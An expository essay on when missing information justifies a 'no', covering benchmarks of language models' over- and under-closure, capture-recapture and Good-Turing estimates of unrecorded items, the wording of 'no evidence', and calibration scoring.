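If a railway timetable shows no train at 3 a.m., a traveller can conclude that none is scheduled. This reasoning relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything a source doesn't list as false. A magazine's selection of scenic train journeys may leave out routes that exist, so its readers should use the open-world assumption, which treats anything unlisted as unknown.

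The closed-world assumption is right when a source is complete and its scope includes the question. Suppose the village church has a complete register of everyone buried in its churchyard. If a name isn't in the register, that person isn't buried there. But the register doesn't record what families put in the graves, so it can't show whether they used grain.

Many sources are complete on some matters and not on others. Under a local closed-world assumption, a missing item counts as false only where the source is complete. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated home that follows this rule. The agent concludes that an object isn't in a container only after opening the container and receiving a full list of its contents. It draws no conclusion about places it hasn't inspected.

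The best answer about the market town is "probably not", which neither assumption gives. The closed-world assumption is too strong because it sets the detection probability in the likelihood ratio to 1, and the town's newspaper didn't report every custom. The open-world assumption gives the empty search no weight, even though finding nothing is strong evidence against the custom.

### Same facts, different coverage

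*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a source is complete enough to justify a "no". The main part of its benchmark, CROWN-QA, has 2,500 matched pairs of examples. The examples in each pair have the same question and facts, none of which supports a "yes", and differ only in how they describe the source's coverage.

In one pair, the task is to determine whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, given a list of three titles without that phrase. In one version the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the right answer is "no". In the other they come from the "highlights digest", so the right answer is "unknown". Other pairs concern student records, grant eligibility, drug warnings and legal rules.

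In half the pairs, the insufficient source is partial, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete but doesn't cover the whole question. For example, it might list every paper in a conference's main track when the question asks about all tracks.

Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. They measured over-closure, which is answering "no" when the evidence is too incomplete to justify it, and under-closure, which is answering "unknown" when the evidence does justify "no". With a plain prompt that didn't explain the rule, all three models made over-closure errors more often than under-closure errors.

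| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Both answers in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |

Someone who answered by tossing a coin would get both answers right in 25 percent of pairs, slightly more often than Gemma did.

The models did worse with partial sources than with sources that had the wrong scope. Haiku got both answers right in 69.0 percent of pairs with a scope mismatch but 26.1 percent of pairs with a partial source. For Gemma, the figures were 44.2 and 2.1 percent.

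The models did worst when the text only implied whether a source was complete. In these 312 pairs, the complete sources had names such as "master index" or "canonical register", and the partial ones had names such as "activity feed" or "briefing summary". For the partial sources, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" in 24.7 percent of cases, Haiku in 13.1 percent and Gemma in none. The models did much better on the complete sources, but mainly because they answered "no" to almost everything.

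| Model | Answered "no" for a complete source (right) | Answered "no" for a partial source (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 75.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 100% |

A "no" from these models is therefore very weak evidence of whether the source was complete. If half of all sources were complete, a "no" from Qwen or Haiku would raise the chance that the source was complete from 50 to only about 53 percent. This kind of wording also matters most for thinly documented communities, because few writers list what they left out, and the district officer, for example, didn't note that he had missed the funerals.

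Some of the labels are disputable. A briefing summary could happen to list every item, and Min and colleagues based the right answers on how they built each example, not on a survey of readers. But the models' errors still count, since "unknown" is the sensible answer when a reader can't tell whether a list is complete.

### What better prompts changed

Min and colleagues then tried six other prompts. One stated the rule that answering "no" requires evidence that is complete for the exact scope of the question. Three others each added one element to that rule: an instruction to reason step by step, an instruction to answer "unknown" when in doubt, or a second pass in which the model reviewed its first answer. The last two asked for a "certificate", in which the model describes the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence, then judges whether the evidence is complete. Each cell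 in the table gives the over-closure percentage followed by the under-closure percentage.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule and reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule and caution | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule and review | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
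| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate and reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

Stating the rule helped every model overall, and reasoning with the rule helped further. The other changes often reduced one kind of mistake but increased another. Telling Qwen to be cautious halved how often it wrongly answered "no", but more than doubled how often it answered "unknown" when the source justified "no". Telling Qwen to review its answers also made it answer "unknown" more often, including for 42.3 percent of the sources that justified "no". The same instruction made Gemma more likely to answer "no" wrongly.

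Under-closure, or answering "unknown" when the evidence is complete enough to answer "no", also causes problems. If a pharmacist has the complete list of warnings for a drug and asks about a condition that isn't on it, the assistant should say that it isn't listed. An assistant that answered "unknown" to every question would be useless. A prompt that makes a model more careful about the poorly documented village could make it less helpful about the well-documented town.

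With the rule and reasoning, the models got both answers right in 95 to 100 percent of the pairs where the text stated whether the source was complete. Reasoning worked much less well when the text only implied that the source was incomplete. Qwen was then right on 16.0 percent of the partial sources, Haiku on 22.1 percent and Gemma on 6.7 percent. Qwen and Haiku did better on these sources with the rule alone.

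Another group of examples prominently mentioned a complete source, but the facts shown came from elsewhere or covered only part of it. Adding reasoning to the certificate prompt lowered accuracy on the partial versions by 30 percentage points for Qwen and 37 for Haiku. Web pages can mislead models in the same way. A local history site might mention that the district archive has every register since 1850 but quote only five entries, and a model could mistake those five for the complete record.

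### Where the judgement went wrong

Min and colleagues compared each field of the certificates with the right answer and assigned every failure to the earliest wrong field, which shows where the models' written answers first went wrong.

- The description of what the evidence covers was the first mistake in 50.1 percent of Qwen's failures, 45.4 percent of Haiku's and 72.0 percent of Gemma's.
- The description of what the question asks was the first mistake in about a quarter of each model's failures.
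- The final judgement was the first mistake in 25.5 percent of Qwen's failures, 30.7 percent of Haiku's and 1.3 percent of Gemma's.

Gemma therefore almost never drew the wrong conclusion from a correct description. It usually described a partial source as complete and then applied the rule to that description. The certificates record only what the models wrote, and a model may reach its answer in some other way. But if the descriptions reflect how the models decide, the models need better information about how much a source covers, and explaining again how to reason from missing evidence won't help much.

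### Real documents

Min and colleagues repeated the test with 533 sets of examples from real documents. About half used lists of research papers from language-technology conferences, and the rest used official US drug labels. Each set had one question and three extracts: a complete source, a source that was complete only for a narrower scope, and a partial source. For atropine, for instance, the extracts were the full section of warnings, one subsection of it, and the label's "Highlights", which state that they don't include all the necessary information.

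On the conference lists, partial sources were again at least as hard as narrower ones for every model and prompt. With a plain prompt, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" for 73.7 percent of the partial lists, Haiku for 20.3 percent and Gemma for 0.8 percent. With the rule and reasoning, Haiku's rate rose only to 27.8 percent and Gemma's to 3.4 percent.

Qwen scored better on the partial conference lists partly because it answered "unknown" so often. But it correctly answered "no" for only 35.0 percent of the complete lists with the plain prompt, and for none of them when the prompt stated the rule. Adding reasoning raised its score on the complete lists to 88.7 percent.

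The models did better on the drug labels. With the rule and reasoning, all three answered "unknown" for every subsection and for at least 85 percent of the Highlights, while still answering "no" for at least 94 percent of the complete sections. A label's numbered headings and explicit warning make it easier to see what the label covers, and writing about a village rarely has either.

The benchmark tested only small models, and the testers supplied all the evidence, so no model had to search or judge its own search. None of the questions was about what a community believes or does. The models also had to choose between "no" and "unknown", so they couldn't answer "probably not", which is the best answer about the market town. In an ordinary conversation, a model could also write "I found no mention of it".

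### Tests of missing text and of declining to answer

Two benchmarks from 2025 have similar names but test other skills. AbsenceBench tests whether a model can identify what someone has removed from a text. AbstentionBench tests whether models decline questions that they can't or shouldn't answer, and reports that reasoning models do badly at this.

For the churchyard register, a task like those in AbsenceBench would be to spot an entry deleted from a copy. One like those in AbstentionBench would be to decline to say what a long-dead villager was thinking at a funeral. One like those in CROWN-QA would be to decide whether the register is complete enough to show that a person isn't buried there. A model that always answered "unknown" would never answer an unanswerable question, but it would get half the answers in the matched pairs wrong.

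Political fact-checking is a test closer to everyday use. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how 15 models rated more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The models could choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer "not enough information". In one set of tests, the models also received summaries of the three, six or nine PolitiFact articles that best matched the claim.

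In those tests, the models typically answered "not enough information" for fewer than 10 percent of claims. The summaries included the article about the claim itself in 97 percent of cases, so the models usually did have enough information, and the low rate alone doesn't show overconfidence. But DeVerna and colleagues found that models often gave a rating when the right article was missing and sometimes declined to give one when it was there.

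This definition of missing information is rough, since a model might have learned the answer in training or find it in a related article. The models answered "not enough information" almost twice as often for "pants on fire" claims, for which the right article was missing more often. This suggests that the models respond somewhat, but not reliably, to a failed search.

The study also shows that the effect of web search can vary greatly between models. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each of the six ratings equal weight, GPT-4o scored 0.26 from memory and 0.76 with web search, and it linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46 percent of its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.32 from memory and 0.27 with search, and it almost never cited a page. These models are now old, but GPT-4o's large gain depended on professional reporters having already investigated the claim and published the answer,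 which nobody has done for the village.

### Stronger models

The best recent models can follow a stated rule about missing information almost perfectly. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested models on the same scenarios under an open-world, a closed-world and a local closed-world rule. On scenarios where the rule changes the right answer, accuracy ranged from 18.23 to 99.31 percent across models. The local rule caused the largest differences. Some models answered "unknown" even when the prompt told them to treat missing information as false.

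ClosureBench prompts specify which assumption the model should use. Someone asking about a village can't provide that, so the model has to judge for itself how complete the record is. Judging coverage was the most common source of error in CROWN-QA, and a high score on ClosureBench doesn't show that a model can do it.

*MExAS* (2026) tests whether leading models can find every matching item in a large collection of documents by running their own searches. The researchers read the final messages from 300 runs to see whether the model warned that its search might be incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave no such warning in 184 of their 200 runs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gave one in 72 of its 100 runs and mentioned some other limit of its method in another 27.

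In one of the 16 OpenAI runs with a warning, the agent reported that it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records, or about 4 percent. With that figure, a user can judge what a missing item means. Without it, a list of results looks complete, and the user may take a missing item as a "no". The contrast between the companies' models suggests that strong agents don't automatically report how far they searched. These agents also searched a fixed collection whose size they could count, which they couldn't do with the open web.

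*GroundEval* (2026) proposes grading the search as well as the answer. In one question, an agent must say whether anyone at a company wrote a report after a particular incident. It gets full credit for "no" only if it checked the places where such a report should be, and a single empty result isn't enough. A company can list those places in advance because it knows where its staff file reports. To grade a "no" about grain in the village's graves the same way, someone would have to know where a record of the custom would be if one existed.

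## How to estimate what a record leaves out

Nobody has a full list of the village's customs, so we can't count how many are missing from the web. Ecologists have the same problem with animals that hide, and epidemiologists with patients who never reach a register. Both estimate what they missed from patterns in what they found, such as how often two surveys record the same animal or patient. Their formulas also work for customs under certain conditions.

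### Repeated visits

Suppose toads live at a pond and an observer has probability p of detecting them on each visit. If the visits are independent, the observer misses the toads on all k visits with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3 and k = 5, that is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

An ecologist doesn't know p in advance. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) shows how to use an occupancy model to estimate it together with ψ, the share of sites where the species lives. If observers hear toads on the second and fourth of five visits, the toads must be there, and with a constant p this history has probability ψp²(1 − p)³. If they hear none on all five visits, either they missed the toads every time or there were none, so the probability is ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ). Software multiplies the probabilities for all the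 sites and finds the values of ψ and p that make the product largest. Sites where observers heard toads on some visits but not others show how often observers overlook toads that are present.

The same method could estimate how many villages bury grain with their dead. Suppose five folklorists independently visit the same 40 villages, and people in 25 villages tell at least one of them about the custom. If the pattern of reports implies that each visit to a village with the custom has a 30 percent chance of uncovering it, then five visits have an 83 percent chance of uncovering it at least once. The estimate is then 25/0.83, or about 30 villages with the custom, including about 5 of the 15 where nobody mentioned it.

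In MacKenzie and colleagues' data, volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 wetland sites in Maryland, or 34 percent. Their model estimated that toads were present at 49 percent of sites, with a standard error of about 13 points, so any share from a quarter to three-quarters was plausible.

The model assumes that no site gains or loses the species during the survey, that detections at different sites are independent, and that nobody reports a species that isn't there. A villager who says yes to please a visitor would violate the last assumption. The model also works poorly when p is low. In simulations with at least five visits, the estimates were roughly unbiased when p was 0.3 or more. With two visits, p had to be at least 0.5, and when p was low, the estimated share sometimes reached 100 percent. In the earlier example, a web search had a 0.045 chance of finding a village custom, which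 is far too low for this model, and repeated web searches aren't independent anyway.

### Two lists

Capture-recapture takes its name from biologists who mark animals, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose a priest lists 60 of a district's customs, a teacher lists 50, and 20 are on both lists. The teacher found a third of the priest's customs. If she found a third of all the others too, her 50 are a third of the total, which is 150. In general,

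N = N_A × N_B / N_AB

where N_A and N_B are the lengths of the lists and N_AB is the number of shared entries. The two lists together contain 90 different customs, so about 60 are on neither.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies this formula to two registers of deaths and gives four conditions for using it. The population must not change, the researcher must match entries correctly, the lists must be independent, and everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. The table shows how the estimate changes when matching or independence fails.

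| Situation | Priest | Teacher | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
| Different names hide five of the matches | 60 | 50 | 15 | 200 |
| The teacher copies 15 more customs from the priest | 60 | 65 | 35 | 111 |

Copying makes the record look more complete than it is. The lists still contain only 90 different customs, but they now seem to cover 81 percent of the total instead of 60 percent. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* warns of the same error, because doctors may be more likely to report a case that a laboratory has also confirmed. Websites that repeat Wikipedia cause the same error online.

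Lists can overlap too much even when nobody copies. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population* describes two counts in seven Cambodian cities, where outreach workers probably tended to go to the same familiar places both times. Folklorists who all stay with the same village host would have a similar problem. If a collector instead deliberately skips whatever an earlier one published, the overlap is too small and the estimated total too large.

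Unequal chances of being listed usually make the estimated total too small. Suppose a district has 100 famous customs, each with a 50 percent chance of appearing on each list, and 100 obscure ones, each with a 10 percent chance. On average, each list has 60 customs and 26 appear on both, so the formula gives about 138 instead of 200. Estimating the famous and obscure customs separately gives 100 for each. The French researchers likewise planned to make separate estimates by any trait, such as age or region, on which their two sources differed significantly.

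You can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that with three lists, a statistical model can include extra terms for pairs that overlap more or less than chance would predict. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* takes a simpler approach, merging all its administrative data into one source before estimating anything. For the village, that would mean treating Wikipedia and the sites that copy it as one list, then looking for a second list in a church archive or in interviews.

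### Customs that come up only once

The Good-Turing method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses a single set of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation is something new. If f₁ items appear exactly once among n observations, that chance is about f₁/n. Suppose interviewers collect 200 mentions of customs, and 30 customs come up only once. The next mention then has roughly a 15 percent chance of being a new custom, if it comes from the same kind of interview.

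The share of mentions that would go to unrecorded customs doesn't show how many of those customs there are, because 15 percent of mentions could be spread over forty rare customs or four thousand. An estimator called Chao1 gives a lower bound of f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of items seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If 30 customs came up once and 15 came up twice, at least 900/30 = 30 more are probably missing.

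Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, used this formula to estimate how much medieval heroic and chivalric fiction has disappeared. They counted 799 works in six languages, surviving in 3,648 handwritten documents. Of these works, 326 survive in only one document and 143 in exactly two, so the formula gives at least 372 lost works. That would mean about 68 percent of the original works survive, with estimates by language ranging from 39 percent for English to 81 percent for Irish.

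An extension of the method put the survival of documents at 9 percent. Book historians had estimated about 7 percent by checking which books in medieval library catalogues still exist, and the agreement between these different methods is good evidence that the estimate is sound. Medieval stories also circulated aloud, but Kestemont and colleagues could include only written ones. Their method estimates losses from the works that appear once or twice in the data, so it doesn't count tales that nobody wrote down.

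Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models' knowledge in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They prompted older models up to 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems and kept the theorems they could confirm on reference sites such as Wikipedia. They then estimated how many more would appear in a hundred times as many answers. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems to ChatGPT-4o's 702, but its estimated total was lower, 1,064 to 1,189.

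Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20 to 50 percent of their estimated knowledge. But 14 of their 36 estimates for theorems and diseases fall in that range, and most of the rest are higher. The method also extrapolates a long way, to a hundred times beyond the data. For a thinly documented community, the confirmation step is a bigger problem, because if a model correctly named a village custom that no reference site mentions, the method would discard it as an invention.

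### Completeness statements

A knowledge base is a database of separate facts, such as which awards Marie Curie won. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to tell how much a knowledge base leaves out. For a given question, it defines recall as the number of matching facts in the base divided by the number that are true in the world. The base is complete on that question when its recall is 1.

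The most direct evidence of what a record leaves out is a statement by someone who knows. A completeness statement says that a list includes everything of a certain kind, such as all the students Curie supervised, which justifies answering "no" about any other name. It can include a date, since lists go out of date. A cardinality statement gives the true number of items. If Curie won 37 awards and the knowledge base lists 2, its recall is 2/37, or 5.4 percent. A folklorist could write "the elders named 40 funeral customs, and I describe 12", and readers would know that the account covers 30 percent of the customs the elders named.

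Without such statements, software can look for indirect signs. One method treats a list as complete if its subject has a long Wikipedia page, or if the list hasn't changed in recent versions. Combining several signs worked very well for nine of the ten relations researchers tested in two large knowledge bases, although it remained hard to tell whether someone had another spouse. But a village's entry may be unchanged because nobody maintains it, so this method could mistake neglect for completeness.

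Another common rule assumes that if a knowledge base lists one answer, it lists them all. That is reasonable for birthplaces but not for the disputed facts that Pan and colleagues asked language models about. As open-weight models increased in size, the share of questions on which they gave only some of the documented answers rose from 17 percent to as much as 59 percent.

Some researchers estimate the size of a category in the knowledge base Wikidata with a form of Good-Turing:

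N = D / (1 − f₁/n)

The estimated total for a category is the number of entries it has, divided by the share of entries edited in some period that people edited more than once. If 100 customs have entries, and people edited 50 of them, 30 more than once, the estimate is 100/0.6, or about 167 customs. The estimates converged on the true total for five of eight categories.

This estimate treats each edit as a random draw from the real world. Razniewski and colleagues stress that the sample must come from the world, not from the knowledge base itself, and they recommend such statistical estimates only as a last resort. Editors who work from published sources are sampling those sources, so their edits can't show how many customs the sources leave out.

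A language model might also judge whether a list is complete. In one example from the survey, ChatGPT correctly said that Albert Einstein had published more than the 75 articles listed in Wikidata, and it estimated the total at about 300. But Razniewski and colleagues warn that models make things up about obscure subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) describes a more controlled test in which researchers trained models on diary entries and then asked them for every entry by one person. Models that were too small, or had too little training data, recalled an arbitrary number of entries, missing some or inventing others.

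*GPTKB v1.5* (2025) builds a knowledge base of 100 million statements by repeatedly querying GPT-4.1. This can reveal knowledge that no experimenter thought to test for, but checking it against the village's customs would still require a list of them.

Making that list requires defining what belongs on it. Einstein played the violin, but Razniewski and colleagues ask whether going for walks or eating chocolate also counts as a hobby. If only one family in a village always puts a coin in the grave, researchers have to decide whether that is a village custom before they can calculate what share of customs the web covers.

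### Checking the record in the field

Several studies have compared a record with what researchers found in the field. Weigell (2023), in *Data coverage, richness, and quality of OpenStreetMap for special interest tags*, searched for wayside crosses in Upper Bavaria by car, by bicycle and on foot. OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, had an average of 0.5 crosses per square kilometre, while Weigell's most thorough searches, in three municipalities, found up to 1.7. From the fieldwork he estimated that the region has 14,000 to 32,000 crosses and that the map shows between a sixth and a third of them.

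He also checked the map against Bavaria's official heritage list. The map had a cross within 30 metres of the listed location for 45.6 percent of the listed objects in Upper Franconia but only 15.2 percent in Lower Bavaria. Coverage of these roadside objects therefore differed threefold between two districts of one wealthy state, so a single figure for "rural Germany" would be wrong for both.

The closest comparison for traditional knowledge is *Ethnobotanical Knowledge Is Vastly Under-Documented in Northwestern South America* (Cámara-Leret, Paniagua-Zambrana and colleagues, 2014). The researchers interviewed 2,201 people in 68 communities in Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia about how they used palms, and compared the 87,886 reports with 255 publications from the previous 60 years. A great deal of what people reported was missing from the publications. The researchers chose palms partly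 because they appear so often in the literature, so less popular plants are probably documented even less completely.

The comparison can also show which cases a record tends to miss. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) checked a reference list of floods against Wikipedia and calculated the share that Wikipedia included, grouped by the country's vulnerability, population and proportion of English speakers, and by the number of deaths. A similar breakdown for customs would give a detection probability for each kind of community and each topic.

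A survey is sometimes enough to estimate how much better a record covers one group than another. In a 2021 Pew Research Center study of online sermons, 51 percent of the congregations had more than 200 members, compared with 34 percent of congregations nationwide. Dividing 0.51/0.34 by 0.49/0.66 gives about 2, so a large congregation was roughly twice as likely as a smaller one to be in the study. The ratio is approximate because the national figure dates from 2012, but calculating it doesn't require knowing the total number of congregations.

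### The sample the village would need

To measure how well the web covers the village and the town, researchers would need a sample of customs that doesn't come from the web. They could draw households at random from a census that includes places with no online presence. Recruiting people online would defeat the purpose, so *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) surveyed students at Indian public universities, which reserve places for disadvantaged groups. That reaches more of society than an online panel does, but it still misses an elderly farmer who never attended university.

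Interviewers would have to ask in the local language and more than once. *Ethnobotanical Knowledge, Cultural Resilience, and the Sustainability of Canthium lallanii in Eshowe*, based on interviews in 100 South African homesteads about a plant with edible fruit, cautions that people who answer from memory without prompts may leave out less prominent uses. A second interviewer could read out a list of specific customs, including a few invented ones to identify people who agree with everything. Interviewers should also ask where people learned of each custom. If a villager read about a custom online, her answer isn't independent of the web and makes the web's coverage look more complete than it is.

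The researchers would then search for each confirmed custom. Suppose they find 36 of 40 from the town and 2 of 40 from the village. The detection probabilities are 90 and 5 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the village runs from about 1 to 17 percent. Even at 17 percent, failing to find a custom would be weak evidence that the village lacks it. If they had searched for 30 customs and found none, the upper limit would be about 3/30, or 10 percent. To estimate the false-report probability, they would also search for customs that villagers agree they never had. They would need separate figures for different topics, because tourists may photograph the village's festivals but not its funerals.

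None of these methods can count customs that had no chance of reaching the sample. *Female sex workers population size estimation in Rwanda* states that capture-recapture requires every member of the population to have a "non-zero" probability of being encountered. It also notes that people, unlike animals, can refuse capture. If the district has another 100 rites that nobody will describe to an outsider, the priest still lists 60 customs and the teacher 50, and the formula still gives 150. An interviewer can record that an elder declined to discuss burials, which shows where the count is incomplete but not whether the elder was withholding one rite or twenty.

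## How models can state and learn the right uncertainty

A model can correctly judge how much a record covers and still mislead a user with its wording. For example, the sentence "There is no evidence that villagers bury grain with their dead" is true if nobody has looked, and also if three folklorists asked every family and heard only denials.

### What "no evidence" can mean

Medical writers have dealt with this ambiguity for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all. If there is, they advise looking for an estimate of the effect and its margin of error.

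One of their examples is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the difference that doctors cared about was real, the trial had only a 5 percent chance of a statistically significant result. By convention, it had the same chance if there was no difference. A nonsignificant result was therefore about 95 percent likely in both cases, a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it provided almost no evidence about whether that difference existed. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

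Public bodies use the same ambiguous wording. In April 2020 the World Health Organization said there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected from a second infection. As *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out, this could mean that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it, or that they hadn't looked yet. The first reading suggests there is probably no immunity, and the second leaves the question open.

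BCM's style guide *Language of evidence* (2024) recommends avoiding the word "evidence" where possible and describing the studies instead. A group at Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, recommends different wording for each situation in *Describing results* (Ryan, Synnot and Hill, 2016). A review should say "No studies were found that looked at" an outcome when nobody has studied it. If studies exist but are very weak, it should say "We are uncertain whether" the treatment works. Only good studies that found no important effect justify "little or no difference", with "probably" or "may" added when the evidence is less certain.

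*Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a 2026 review of liquorice compounds in cancer treatment, applies a similar rule to its own literature search. It treats "not identified by our search" as the only negative claim a search can support, and dates each one. A reader can then show that a claim was wrong by finding an earlier paper that the search missed.

These distinctions carry over to customs and beliefs.

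| Wording | What it reports | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no evidence of this custom." | Unclear | Nothing definite |
| "I found no mention of this custom." | One search came back empty | It depends on how much the search covered |
| "Three folklorists asked 40 families about it, and none described it." | People looked in the right place | The custom is probably absent, unless villagers keep it secret |
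| "This village is thinly documented, so my finding nothing tells you little." | One search came back empty and had little chance of success | Belief should stay about where it was |

The last wording is right for the hill village but would be misleading for the market town.

### How readers take hedges

Words such as "possible" and "probably" are imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of about 42 percent. It draws on papers by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz (1990) on how people interpret such words and by van Tiel and colleagues (2022) on how people use them. A user who reads "it's possible that villagers buried grain" could therefore think this was unlikely or very likely.

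The meaning of a hedge also depends on context. In other studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people read the same word as a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. Meanings may also differ between languages, so translation could make a careful English hedge stronger or weaker. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests this with human judgements of hedges in seven languages, including Hindi and Japanese.

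Numbers are less ambiguous than words, and listeners tend to prefer them, but "49 percent" suggests a precision that nobody has about the village. People usually treat round numbers as approximate, so "roughly even odds" is a better choice. Some readers also find probabilities hard to interpret, so it helps to give the reason along with the estimate. A reader who learns that the search covered almost nothing can judge the empty result without working out what "possible" means.

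### Three answers

The following answers and their search results are invented. The first responds to a question about whether members of a small independent Pentecostal church think someone baptised as a baby must be baptised again.

> They probably do, because most Pentecostal churches baptise only people old enough to declare their faith. But I'm guessing from similar churches. This church's website gives only its address and service times, and I found no sermons or statement of faith. A written statement would change my answer about what the church teaches, though members may not all agree with it. You could ask the pastor what the church teaches and ask members whether they agree.

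The second concerns a rural market town, whose newspaper closed in 2010. Do people there light a bonfire after the harvest?

> There was probably no regular harvest bonfire before 2010. I searched the weekly newspaper's archive from 1950 until the paper closed in 2010 and found no mention of one. I can't say much about the years since, because I found only council minutes and a few shop websites. Dated photographs would change my answer. The town has a private Facebook group that I can't read, and its members or a local farmer would probably know.

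The third is about grain burials in the hill village, where people pass on their history by word of mouth.

> I searched in English and the local language and found no mention of grain in this village's graves, but that is weak evidence because the longest account online is by an official who spent a week there on land disputes. Few places bury grain with their dead, so without other information I'd think it unlikely. If someone from the village told you about it, that is better evidence than my search. Older residents would know, though they may prefer not to discuss burials.

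All three answers give the user an estimate. In the first and third, the model bases the estimate on what is common elsewhere and states this. The second gives different levels of confidence for two periods in the same town. If a model hasn't searched, it should state that it is answering from memory.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Good wording is of little use if the estimate is wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its statements are true. For example, about 9 percent of the claims it gives a 9 percent chance should be true.

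A common way to score such estimates is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of claims, cᵢ is the probability the model gave to claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a claim a 9 percent chance scores 0.09², or about 0.008, if the claim is false, and 0.91², or about 0.83, if it is true.

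The score rewards honest estimates. Suppose a share q of some set of claims is true and a model gives each one probability c. Its expected score is

(c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the model does best by choosing c = q. It can't improve its score by exaggerating its confidence or hedging too much.

### Why calibration must hold within groups

Suppose a search finds nothing for each of 1,000 claims about customs. Of these claims, 900 concern well-documented places, and 45 of them (5 percent) are true. The other 100 concern thinly documented places, and 45 of them (45 percent) are true. In total, 90 of the 1,000 claims (9 percent) are true.

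A model that assigns every claim a probability of 9 percent is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong about both groups. Its estimate is nearly twice the true rate for the well-documented places and a fifth of the true rate for the thinly documented ones. Its Brier score over all 1,000 claims is 0.0819. A model that assigns 5 percent to the first group and 45 percent to the second would have a better score of 0.0675.

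The smaller the thinly documented group, the less its errors affect the overall score. If it supplied only 10 of the 1,000 claims and the rates within each group stayed the same, telling the groups apart would improve the score by less than 0.002. Developers could easily overlook such a small difference, even though people in those 10 places would keep getting bad answers.

In 2018 the computer scientist Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement called multicalibration. It asks for calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. For every group and every confidence level v that the model uses, the share of true claims must be close to v:

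| share true among claims in the group that received confidence v − v | ≤ α

The vertical bars at the two ends mean the absolute size of the difference, and α is the largest error the developer will tolerate. In practice, the developer ignores combinations with too few claims to measure.

To get there, a developer searches for a group and a confidence level where the average is off by more than α, moves those predictions to the right level, and repeats. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the group's share of all claims times the square of the error. In the example, moving the thinly documented claims from 9 to 45 percent lowers it by 0.1 × 0.36², or about 0.013. Moving the others from 9 to 5 percent lowers it by 0.9 × 0.04², or about 0.0014. Because the score can't fall below zero, the process must end.

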